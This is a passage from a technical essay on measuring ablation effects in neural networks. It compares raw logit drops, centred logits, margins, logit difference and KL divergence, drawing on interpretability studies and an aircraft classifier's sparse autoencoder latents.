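Srinivas and Fleuret accept that logit gradients in standard networks are highly structured, and cite studies in which these gradients predicted how a model responds to larger changes in the image. They suggest that the implicit density model happens to resemble the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs, adding a training term that made the density model more realistic. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, and making the density model less realistic had the opposite effect.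 The added term also reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 72.2%.

That may explain why logit gradients produce sensible heatmaps. A simpler argument, which needs only the standard training loss, explains why shared shifts may be small in the first place:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit f_c is p_c − t_c. Both the probabilities and the targets sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes.
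2. If the output layer computes f_c = w_c·h + b_c, the gradient with respect to the weight vector w_c is (p_c − t_c)h. The activation vector h is the same for every class, so these gradients also sum to zero.
3. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of each gradient. Let S = Σ_c w_c be the sum of the output weight vectors. The changes to the individual vectors cancel, and S stays exactly where it started.
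4. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. It therefore multiplies S by the same factor, and nothing in the loss pushes S back up.

The result also holds for batches of images and for gradient descent with momentum, because both only add up gradients that already sum to zero. It matters because the average logit over C classes depends on the activations only through S:

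average logit = (S·h + Σ_c b_c) / C

If S is zero, the average logit is the same constant for every input and every ablation upstream of the output layer. Shifting all the logits by a nonzero t would shift their average by t, so no such shift can occur.

In practice, S starts out small but not at zero. If training begins from independent random weight vectors, the average of 1,000 of them is typically about 3% (1/√1000) as long as a single one. Weight decay can also take a long time to shrink S. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it takes 100,000 steps to reduce S to 37% of its original length. The argument fits the weak shifts in the normally trained ResNet-152, but it doesn't explain why the shifts were larger after adversarial training.

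It is also only approximate for networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Suppose the gradients for one position in three classes' weight vectors are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to zero. On Adam's first step, the rescaling turns them into roughly −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1, so S moves. With a large vocabulary, almost every token is a wrong answer at any given step, and the gradients for all the wrong tokens point in the same direction, so rescaling can push many weight vectors the same way at once. Weight decay still pulls S towards zero, but these updates can push it away. Anyone using raw logits from an Adam-trained language model therefore has less reason to assume that the average logit stays constant.

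### Centring the logits

The repair is to subtract the average logit for each input:

centred f_c(x) = f_c(x) − (1/C) Σ_k f_k(x)

In the shift example, the average logit is 4 before the ablation and 2 after. A's centred logit is 8 − 4 = 4 before and 6 − 2 = 4 after, so the centred drop is zero. In general, the centred drop is Δf_y minus the drop in the average logit. Reporting the drop in the average separately would show how much of a raw drop all the classes shared. With two classes, the centred logit is half the margin.

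*The Hydra Effect* centres all its logits in this way. It studies a language model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. It applies resample ablation to one layer at a time, using values from 15 other prompts, and records the change in the centred logit of the token that the model originally ranked highest. The change is the value after ablation minus the value before, so a fall in the logit is negative.

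Centring also has a weakness, because the average gives every class the same weight. Suppose an ablation in the four-class example lowers only D's logit, from 0 to −4. The average falls from 4 to 3, so A's centred logit rises from 4 to 5. But A's probability rises by only about 0.0003, because D's probability was already very small. With thousands of classes, one irrelevant logit hardly changes the average, but a large group of them moving together can still change it noticeably.

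Lerma and Lucas suggest a different score that also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit: the logarithm of the softmax probability. It subtracts log Σ_k exp(f_k) instead of the average logit, so classes with negligible probability barely affect it. In their preliminary tests, heatmaps based on this score mostly looked the same as those based on ordinary probabilities.

### A study that defines reliance by a logit drop

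Some recent work still uses the raw logit to decide what a classifier depends on. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied visual cues that a classifier shouldn't need, such as the water behind a waterbird. They edited each image to remove the cue and measured the fall in the logit of the originally predicted class c:

Δ_q = f_c(image) − f_c(image without the cue)

They treat a positive Δ_q as a sign that the classifier relies on the cue, and keep only the image–cue pairs with a drop of at least 0.5. About 51% of the candidates meet this threshold.

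They then asked how deep in the network it is still possible to undo the cue's effect. At each layer, they took the activations at the cue's location and replaced them with the activations from the edited image. The score for layer l is the resulting logit drop as a fraction of the drop from editing the image itself:

W_l = [f_c(image) − f_c(after replacement at layer l)] / Δ_q

A score near 1 means the replacement reproduces the full effect of removing the cue, and a score near 0 means it has almost no effect. The paper calls the cue locked in if the score stays at or below 0.20 for three consecutive layers. In the main experiments, between 86% and 93% of the pairs reached this state, typically about 60% of the way through the network.

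A shared shift could distort both steps. If removing the water lowered both class logits by 0.6, the pair would pass the threshold although the probabilities hadn't changed. A shift in the other direction could hide a real effect. About 11% of the candidates had drops between 0.25 and 0.5, and about 8% had drops between 0.5 and 0.75, so a shift of 0.25 could move any of these pairs across the threshold. A shared shift can also distort the score W_l, because it can change the numerator and denominator by different amounts. Suppose removing the cue lowers the predicted class's logit by 5, of which 4 is shared with the other class. A replacement that reproduced all of the unshared effect and none of the shift would score 1/5 = 0.20, low enough to count towards lock-in.

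The two main datasets have only two classes each, so the training argument is less reassuring for them. The average of two random weight vectors is about 71% as long as one of them, while the average of 1,000 is about 3% as long. Wang and Lu fine-tuned their ResNet-50 with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001. On the bird images, this took only about 2,250 steps, which gave weight decay little time to shrink the sum of the weight vectors. They trained their other network, a vision transformer, with a version of Adam. But with only two classes, the problem is easy to avoid, because subtracting one logit from the other removes any shift they share.

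Another of their measures provides an indirect check on the logit-based score. They trained a module to remove a cue's influence inside the network, then compared the resulting probabilities with those for the edited image. The measure is the distance remaining after this correction divided by the original distance. It uses probabilities, so a shift shared by all the logits can't affect it. The ratio was 0.18 to 0.25 lower for corrections made before the lock-in point than for those made after it, so the logit-based score does carry information about the classifier's output.

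The same measure also suggests that few pairs passed the threshold because of a shift alone. For such a pair, the original distance would be zero, and dividing by it (plus the 0.000001 added to avoid dividing by zero) would usually give a huge number. These values weren't capped, yet the averages before and after lock-in were all below 0.4. Smaller shifts on top of real effects could still move pairs across the threshold and change where lock-in appears to begin.

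## What does the margin add, and what can it hide?

The margin's main advantage over the raw logit is that a shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect it. The margin also measures how close the classifier is to a mistake. An ablation makes a correct prediction incorrect exactly when the margin drop exceeds the original margin, because the new margin, m(x) − Δm, is then negative. The true-class logit drop has no such threshold. With logits of 8, 5, 3 and 0, the original margin is 8 − 5 = 3, so the margin drop must be more than 3 to change the prediction.

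The margin drop also registers features that work by lowering a competing class's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that appears twice in a prompt. When John appears twice and the answer is Mary, ablating this component raises John's logit by 1 and leaves Mary's unchanged. The true-class logit drop is zero, but Mary's lead falls by 1. For the same reason, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit over all four options in multiple-choice questions.

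### Components that raise several answers at once

Zhang and Nanda argue for logit difference by imagining an attention head that raises the logit of every name. On the prompt about John and Mary, this head is useful, because the next word should be a name, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two. With invented logits:

| | Mary | John | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the head | 16 | 13 | 12 |
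| Without the head | 13 | 10 | 12 |

Mary's logit falls by 3, so the head looks important. But the logit difference between Mary and John is 3 in both runs. Zhang and Nanda consider this unchanged difference the right result for a researcher looking for the mechanism that picks the correct name.

Their argument depends on fixing John as the rival. If the rival can be any token in the vocabulary, "the" overtakes John once the head is ablated, and Mary's margin falls from 3 to 1. The argument also depends on the ablation changing the head's output, as Zhang and Nanda note. Replacing the output with its value from a prompt about two other people might barely change it, and then no metric would detect the head.

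### Why this class and not that one?

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes two questions about a prediction, "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is an alternative. A raw logit is relevant to the first question, and a margin to the second. For a correctly classified input, the margin drop measures how much a feature contributes to P's lead over the rival class, Q.

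Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows how this contrast is built into probabilities. If H_c is the Grad-CAM heatmap for class c's logit, the heatmap for its probability is

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (H_c − H_k)

The probability heatmap is therefore a weighted sum of contrasts between class c and each competitor. When the logits change slightly, the change in probability is a sum of the changes in fixed-rival margins, with the same weights. The margin includes only the term with the largest weight. With logits of 8, 5, 3 and 0, that term is A's lead over B, which gets 88% of the total weight.

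In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18's logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog. The probability heatmap didn't, because it subtracts the boxer's heatmap. But when the same network identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, all the weights p_k were almost zero, so the probability heatmap didn't highlight the animal. The margin avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply its one contrast by a probability.

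Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study of contrastive explanations by Wang and Wang. They changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs very slightly, following one of four gradients, and recorded how nine classifiers responded:

| Gradient | What mainly rose |
| --- | --- |
| Correct class's logit | Logit |
| Logit minus the average of the other classes' logits | Logit |
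| Logit minus the strongest competitor's logit (the margin) | Probability and accuracy |
| Logit minus an average of the others that gives likelier classes more weight | Probability and accuracy |

They regard this outcome as largely expected, since the weighted gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability. More surprisingly, subtracting the average of the other classes, as in the second row, gives the centred logit multiplied by C/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. Centring removes shifts shared by all classes, but with many classes the result depends little on the closest competitor. Heatmaps based on the first two gradients were also extremely similar.

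The contrast matters most when there is a close competitor. Eriksson and colleagues took bird photographs for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that supported the top class. The top class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.712 to 0.747 when they chose the regions by logit, and to 0.858 when they chose them by weighted contrast. For photographs with no close competitor, the two methods gave almost the same result. The top class's probability fell from 0.985 to 0.981 with the logit and to 0.979 with the weighted contrast.

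### Evidence that supports the rival too

The subtraction that makes the margin useful also discards information. These invented ablations all start from the same four-class classifier, with A correct:

| | A | B | C | D | Δf_y | Δm | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before ablation | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | | | 0.946 |
| A and B fall | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.907 |
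| Only A falls | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.704 |
| Only B rises | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.727 |
| Every logit halves | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.756 |
| C and D rise | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |

When the logits of A and B both fall by 2, the margin drop is zero, but A becomes less probable because C, now level with B, rises in probability from 0.006 to 0.045. The feature was evidence for A or B over the other two classes, and the classifier's confidence in A depended on it. Some latents in Sharma's aircraft classifier come close to this pattern.

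A logit difference cancels out the effect of the all-names head in the same way. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it is a drawback when testing whether the prediction depends on the head at all.

The margin hides such a feature only up to a point. Suppose that the ablation lowers A and B by s and leaves C and D alone. A's lead over B stays at 3, and its lead over C shrinks to 5 − s. The margin is the smaller of the two, so

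Δm = max(0, s − 2)

where 2 is the original gap between B and C. The margin starts to fall only once C has overtaken B.

### Which logit moved?

A margin drop of 2 can mean that the correct class's logit fell by 2 or that its rival's rose by 2. The third and fourth rows of the table have the same margin drop and similar probabilities for A, but the feature in the third row was supporting A, while the one in the fourth was suppressing B. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits to tell these mechanisms apart.

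The ablation may even raise the correct class's logit. If the logits change from 8, 5, 3 and 0 to 9, 8, 3 and 0, the margin drop is again 2, even though A's logit rises by 1. The feature was suppressing both A and B, but it suppressed B more.

### General damage

Halving every logit reduces the margin from 3 to 1.5. An ablation could have roughly this effect by disrupting the network's later layers, without removing anything specific to class A. If the ablation multiplies every logit by a number k between 0 and 1, then

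Δm = (1 − k) m(x)

The same damage therefore produces a larger drop on inputs with a larger margin. At k = 0.5, an input with a margin of 10 loses 5. To check for this kind of damage, one can compare the correct class's leads over each of the other classes. In the table, halving the logits cuts A's leads over B, C and D by the same fraction, from 3, 5 and 8 to 1.5, 2.5 and 4. Removing a more specific feature would usually change some leads by a larger fraction than others.

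Heimersheim and Nanda warn about experiments in which damage looks like repair. These use denoising, which restores one component's clean activation in a corrupted run. If the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one is about the Colosseum, the question is whether restoring the component brings back "Paris". As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, Logit(Paris) − Logit(Rome) should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the two:

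recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that only halves every logit changes the difference from −3 to −1.5, so the recovery is 1.5/6, or 25%. A patch that makes every logit equal gives a recovery of 50%. Both patches just weaken the model's preference for Rome, without restoring any information about the Eiffel Tower.

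When the researcher instead ablates a component in the clean run, the same damage reduces a positive margin and looks like dependence. This is less misleading, because the model did need the component's normal value to work properly, though perhaps not for this particular decision. Shrinking all the logits can't reverse the sign of a margin in either kind of experiment, so a denoising patch that changes the answer from Rome to Paris must have done more than shrink them.

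Heimersheim and Nanda say that probability is less prone to this false recovery. If the output is spread evenly over tens of thousands of tokens, Paris has almost no probability, so the patch doesn't appear to have restored the answer.

The risk also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Swapping one name for another makes the model prefer the wrong name, so a damaging patch can weaken that preference and look like recovery. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name. The heads that copy names then divided their attention almost evenly between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21), compared with 0.58 on the right name in the clean run. False recovery is less of a risk when the model has little preference for the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda still recommend swapping names, because the noise puts the model into states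 that never occurred in training.

### Only one rival counts

In the last row of the table, C and D rise to the level of B, and A's probability falls to 0.870 although both drops are zero. The effect can be much larger with more classes. For a classifier with C classes and a margin of m, the correct class's probability can lie anywhere between

1 / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

With 1,000 classes and a margin of 3, A's probability can be anywhere between 0.020 and 0.953. Suppose that A's logit is 8, one competitor's is 5 and the other 998 are 0. If an ablation raises those 998 logits to 5, A's probability falls from 0.72 to 0.02, but its logit and margin stay the same.

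The rival can also differ between inputs, so an average margin drop may combine comparisons with different classes. A feature might help the classifier tell a Boeing 747 from an A330 but make it harder to tell a 747 from a Dash 8. If removing the feature lowers the margin by 2 when the A330 is the rival and raises it by 2 when the Dash 8 is, the average margin drop over equal numbers of each is zero.

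Fixing the rival in advance avoids this mixture but requires choosing one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for suitable pairs of tokens in language models' failures on four standard benchmarks. Each pair consisted of the first token that took the model off a correct path and an alternative that would put it back on one, and the wrong token's logit had to be more than 1 higher. They found such pairs for 40.7% of the failures on mathematics problems, 17.0% on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and about 20% on the other two benchmarks. These criteria are strict, but the results suggest that a clear contrast between two tokens is often hard to find outside purpose-built prompts.

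### Effects that cancel

Some components reduce the correct answer's margin, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. Ablating one alone gives a negative drop, which is easy to spot. But ablating several components at once can hide their individual effects. If one head adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2, ablating both can give a margin drop of zero, even though the model uses both.

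*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem in automating the search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a given task. The algorithm works backwards from the output and tries cutting each connection between components. It leaves a connection cut if the metric worsens by less than a threshold. When the metric is logit difference, cutting a connection that hurts the correct answer improves the score, so the algorithm removes it. On the John and Mary task, these searches missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit.

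In one run of an early version of the algorithm, the logit difference of the remaining circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit earlier researchers found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also tried to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it. Whether the algorithm kept a component then depended on whether the current logit difference was above or below the target, and therefore on the order in which it tested components.

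They prefer Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before ablation, p, with the distribution afterwards, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so opposite changes can't give positive and negative values that cancel out. In the earlier table, when A and B both fall by 2, the margin drop is zero but the KL divergence is 0.028. However, KL divergence doesn't show whether the ablation helped or hurt. Raising A's logit from 8 to 10 gives a larger divergence, 0.060, although A's probability rises to 0.992. It also doesn't solve the cancellation problem completely, since two components with exactly opposite effects on the logits can still cancel when a researcher removes both.

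KL divergence also measures changes that may have nothing to do with the task, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so it would detect the all-names head. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they tried, but even with it, their algorithm found the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

It can also cause numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for the language model Pythia-160M, because some tiny probabilities were rounded to zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested a library that scores each connection by KL divergence. In three experiments on GPT-2 models at the default precision, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits produced no such errors. In the experiment with the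 fewest errors, the library still identified all of the 1,000 most important connections, because the wrong scores were small.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep logit difference but use it in two ways. They score a circuit by how much of the full model's logit difference it recovers, with the fully ablated model as zero:

faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_ablated) / (LD_model − LD_ablated)

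A circuit that leaves out harmful components can have a faithfulness above 1. If the logit difference is 5 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 1.25. Mueller and colleagues use two measures, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first increases with faithfulness, which suits a search for components that help with the task. The second counts the distance from 1 as an error, which suits a search for everything the model uses, including components that hurt. Omitting a helpful component and an equally harmful one could still leave faithfulness at 1, but the omissions would have to cancel at every circuit size to have no effect on the second measure.

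## What do the two drops show together that neither shows alone?

Since Δm = Δf_y − Δr, knowing both drops also gives the change in the rival's logit. Different combinations suggest different roles for the feature:

| Correct class's logit | Margin | Rival's logit | What the pattern suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls about as much | Hardly changes | The feature supports the correct class but not its rival |
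| Falls | Hardly changes | Falls about as much | The feature supports both classes, or the ablation shifted every logit |
| Falls | Falls more | Rises | The feature supports the correct class and suppresses its rival |
| Hardly changes | Falls | Rises | The feature suppresses the rival |
| Rises | Rises | Rises less, or falls | The feature works against the correct class |

Many features fall between the top two rows, with a margin drop that is positive but smaller than the logit drop. Such a feature may also partly support the rival class, but general damage to the classifier can produce the same pattern, so the researcher needs to check the other logits to distinguish the two.

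The pattern of the two drops depends on the rival class as well as on the feature. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "prediction neurons", which raise the logits of a related group of tokens. One of them raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. If the correct token is 1970 and its rival is 1971, ablating this neuron should lower both logits and barely change the margin. If the rival is an ordinary word, the correct token's logit and the margin should fall by about the same amount.

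The same paper describes "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of a group of tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis. Ablating one could reduce the margin by raising a rival's logit, without changing the correct token's logit. "Partition neurons" raise the logits of one large group of tokens and lower the rest, so ablating one that raises the correct token and lowers its rival should reduce the margin by more than the correct token's logit. All these effects are predicted from the neurons' output weights, not measured by ablation. The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token was in the group they suppress, and in those cases ablation should raise the correct token's logit.

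### Examples from language models

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) calculated how much each attention head in the language model Pythia-2.8b adds directly to each token's logit on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Relation heads" attend to the words "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, Italy's about as much as the others. "Subject heads" attend to "Colosseum" and raise Italy's logit much more than those of other countries. Zeroing a relation head should therefore lower Italy's logit but barely change its margin over another country, while zeroing a subject head should lower both.

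This prediction depends on the replacement value, as it did for the imagined head that raises every name. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads instead of zeroing them, performance did not fall on average. They take this as evidence that these heads' outputs don't depend on the subject.

Heads that make the correct answer less likely appear early in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave prompts of the John and Mary type to Pythia models saved at different points in training. At an early checkpoint, a 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name to the repeated one on only 32% of prompts. The researchers replaced the output of each of its 144 heads, one at a time. For 21 heads, this raised both the correct name's probability and its margin over two alternatives, the repeated name and a name that wasn't in the prompt.

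The margin includes the unrelated name because the correct name's lead over the repeated name can grow while some other name becomes a stronger competitor. Replacing the outputs of a fixed set of selected heads on new prompts clearly raised the lead over the repeated name in all four models tested. The margin over both alternatives also rose in all four, but its 95% interval excluded zero in only two.

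The tests measured the correct name's probability, not its logit. Further experiments showed that the selected heads copy the repeated name, so removing one can raise the correct name's probability just by lowering the repeated name's logit. The correct name's own logit would rise only if the head had been lowering it, so recording that logit as well would separate the two mechanisms. In the fully trained models, some heads instead help by lowering the repeated name's logit. Removing one of these should produce a margin drop with little or no logit drop.

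### The aircraft study

Sharma's study uses a dataset that Maji, Rahtu and colleagues built from the collections of aircraft spotters (*Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, 2013). It contains 10,000 photographs, 100 for each of 100 variants, and the variants are grouped into the 70 families. Sharma cropped each photograph to the aircraft and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The classifier started from weights trained on ImageNet and reached its best validation accuracy at epoch 12 of fine-tuning.

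The SAE's reconstructions explain 99.8% of the variance in the test activations. Sharma inspected the 100 latents with the highest average activation on their own top 50 test patches and picked eight by hand because they were visually interpretable and differed from one another. These eight respond mainly to landing gear, windows, cockpits, biplane struts, the areas around wings and engines, and the fairings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing.

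On each latent's top 50 patches, Sharma compared removing the latent, at one position or everywhere, with removing a random latent. In separate runs on the photographs themselves, Sharma blurred either the patch or the 3×3 block of patches around it, and compared this with blurring a random part of the same photograph. These are the averages over the eight latents:

| Intervention | Logit drop | Margin drop | Predictions flipped |
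| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent removed at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Random latent removed at one position | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Latent removed everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random latent removed everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Selected patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Random patch blurred | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Selected 3×3 region blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
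| Random 3×3 region blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Removing a selected latent everywhere lowered both the true-class logit and the classification margin much more than removing a random latent did, although a random latent is a weak control if it is mostly inactive on these images. Removing the selected latent still changed no predictions and lowered the correct class's probability by less than 0.001 on average, as one would expect if the classifier was already very confident.

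Blurring the 3×3 region lowered the logit about 46 times as much as removing the latent everywhere. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over several latents and positions, so blurring a region destroys more of it than removing one latent does. Blurring can also make the image unnatural, which may itself lower the logits. The random regions partly control for this because they receive the same blur.

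Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that modifying latents for bird markings predictably changed the species a classifier chose for a photograph. Their procedure can set a latent to any value, not just zero, and a larger change to the latent can have a larger effect, so the absence of flips in the aircraft study doesn't contradict their result.

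### What happened to the rival

On average, the two measures give similar results for the aircraft classifier, but they differ more for individual latents. The next table shows the effect of removing each latent everywhere. Sharma published the first two drops, and the last column is their difference, Δr. A negative Δr means the rival's logit rose.

| Latent and main pattern | Most common family in its top 50 patches | Δf_y | Δm | Δr (inferred) |
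| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3892, wing and engine areas | Boeing 747, 100% | 0.237 | 0.352 | −0.115 |
| 2545, rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 0.073 | 0.114 | −0.041 |
| 2817, landing gear strut and nearby areas | Dash 8, 100% | 0.151 | 0.160 | −0.009 |
| 3822, biplane struts | DH-82, 98% | 0.121 | 0.186 | −0.065 |
| 3807, business-jet windows | Gulfstream, 90% | 0.038 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
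| 1589, cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 6392, airliner windows | Boeing 737, 78% | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0.058 |
| 1420, flap fairings | A330, 36% | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Latents 2545 (landing gear) and 6392 (windows) have almost the same logit drop, 0.073 and 0.074, so by that measure the classifier depends on them about equally. The Boeing 737 is also the most common family for both. But the margin drop is seven times as large for 2545, because removing that latent raised the rival's logit by 0.041 on average, whereas removing 6392 lowered it by 0.058.

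The windows may be shared evidence, since many airliners have similar rows of windows and the closest competitor to a Boeing 737 is probably another airliner. The latent would then help the classifier recognise an airliner but do little to identify which one. Latent 3892 is the clearest example of class-specific evidence. Removing it lowered the correct class's logit by 0.237 and raised the rival's by 0.115, so about a third of the margin drop came from the rise in the rival's logit.

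The other latents fit this interpretation. The rival's logit rose for all five latents with at least 90% of their top patches from one family, and fell for the other three. If whether the rival's logit rose or fell were unrelated to how concentrated the latents were, a split this clean would have a 1 in 56 chance. Removing each latent at only one position gives the same signs, although for latents 2817 and 3807 the difference is so small that it could be due to rounding. This check uses the same latents and photographs, so it is not independent confirmation.

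The pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from eight hand-picked latents and was noticed only after the last column was calculated. The changes for 3807 and 2817 are also small. Removing random latents changed the average rival logit by up to 0.002, not far below the 0.005 change for 3807.

Misclassified photographs could also explain the results for latents 6392 and 1420, since the blurring results for both showed that the classifier had already got some of the photographs wrong. In those cases, the rival is the class the classifier wrongly predicted. If a latent supported that prediction, removing it would lower the rival's logit even if the latent wasn't shared evidence on correctly classified images. The average margin drop of 0.000 for 1420 could therefore combine gains and losses on different photographs. Reporting the drops separately for correct and incorrect predictions would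 settle this.

Layer normalization could also contribute to the rises, because it could amplify what remains after an ablation and raise the rival's logit even if the latent wasn't suppressing it. Δr can also become more negative if a different class becomes the rival after the ablation. Neither effect is likely to explain why the rival's logit rose for some latents and fell for others, but both make the exact values of Δr less reliable as measures of suppression.

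### The same calculation for blurring

The identity applies to blurring too, and gives a different pattern:

| Latent whose 3×3 region is blurred | Logit drop | Margin drop | Δr (inferred) | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3892 | 4.629 | 4.622 | 0.007 | 22% |
| 2545 | 4.303 | 5.693 | −1.390 | 4% |
| 2817 | 5.644 | 5.401 | 0.243 | 24% |
| 3822 | 2.691 | 3.371 | −0.680 | 6% |
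| 3807 | 4.221 | 5.088 | −0.867 | 16% |
| 1589 | 4.765 | 4.795 | −0.030 | 38% |
| 6392 | 3.925 | 4.009 | −0.084 | 12% |
| 1420 | 5.846 | 6.294 | −0.448 | 54% |

When Sharma blurred the image regions for latent 3892, the rival class's logit barely changed on average, but it rose when Sharma removed the latent itself. For latent 6392, the rival's logit rose slightly with blurring but fell when Sharma removed the latent. The region around a wing or a row of windows activates many other features too, and some may support the rival class while others suppress it. A researcher therefore can't tell from the blurring results whether a particular latent carries class-specific or shared evidence.

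### Why the drops usually agree

Removing the latents everywhere gave an average margin drop 1.15 times the logit drop, and blurring the 3×3 regions gave a ratio of 1.09. One would expect a ratio slightly above 1 if the output layer treated all the classes symmetrically.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this symmetry in three types of image classifier on seven datasets. They continued training long after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The activations for each class gathered around a single point, and the class weight vectors approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. They called this neural collapse.

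The angles approach the widest that K vectors can all have between them. In that arrangement, the vectors sum to zero. If each has length a and the cosine between any two is q, taking the product of w_y with the sum gives

a² + (K − 1)a²q = 0, so q = −1/(K − 1)

Now suppose that a feature with activation z points along the correct class's weight vector, so that d is w_y divided by its length. The formula for a linear output layer, Δf_c = z w_c·d, gives

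Δf_y = za

Δf_c = −za/(K − 1) for every other class c

Every competing logit rises by the same amount, so the rival stays the same. The margin drop is

Δm = Δf_y − Δf_c = za[1 + 1/(K − 1)] = [K/(K − 1)] Δf_y

With two classes, the margin drop is twice the logit drop. With 70 classes it is about 1.014 times as large, and with 1,000 about 1.001 times. The two drops are nearly equal when there are many classes because the rise that balances the fall in the correct class's logit is spread over many other classes.

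Part of this result holds without neural collapse. If the weight vectors sum to zero, ablation leaves the average logit unchanged, so the competing logits rise by an average of Δf_y/(K − 1) whatever the feature's direction. Under neural collapse, every competing logit rises by this same amount when the feature points along the correct class's weight vector. For the aircraft classifier, a ratio above 1.014 therefore suggests that ablation raised the rival's logit more than the average competitor's, and a lower ratio suggests that ablation raised it less or lowered it.

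This comparison is approximate because Sharma trained the classifier with AdamW, a version of Adam, and the classifier's weight vectors need not sum to zero. The average of 70 random starting vectors is typically about 12% as long as one of them, which could easily hide an effect of 1.4%.

### Comparing the prediction with the aircraft results

The observed ratios of 1.15 for removing latents and 1.09 for blurring imply that the rival's logit rose by about 15% and 9% of the correct logit's fall. These rises are much larger than the 1/69, or 1.4%, predicted by the symmetric arrangement, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.014.

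Eight latents are too few to show that these averages differ from the prediction. If we treat the latents as a random sample, the average Δr is −0.015 (standard error 0.020) for removal and −0.41 (standard error 0.19) for blurring, where the prediction is −0.07. The individual latents are more informative, because their ratios under removal range from 0 for latent 1420 to 1.56 for latent 2545. The average of 1.15 therefore comes partly from latents with opposite effects on the rival.

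A class-specific feature might suppress the rival much more than the average competitor because of how the training loss updates the weights. On an image of class y, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η(1 − p_y)h to the correct class's weight vector and subtracts ηp_c h from the weight vector of each competitor c. The competitors' probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, so if the rival has half of that total, its weight vector moves half as far away from h as the correct class's vector moves towards it.

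Suppose a feature is active only on images of class y, and the rival class receives a share s of the probability assigned to wrong classes throughout training. The feature should then lower the rival's logit by about s times as much as it raises y's, so the ratio of margin drop to true-class logit drop should be about 1 + s. If all 69 competitors share the wrong-class probability equally, the ratio is 1.014. If one close competitor takes half of it, the ratio is 1.5, close to the values for latents 3892 (1.49), 3822 (1.54) and 2545 (1.56).

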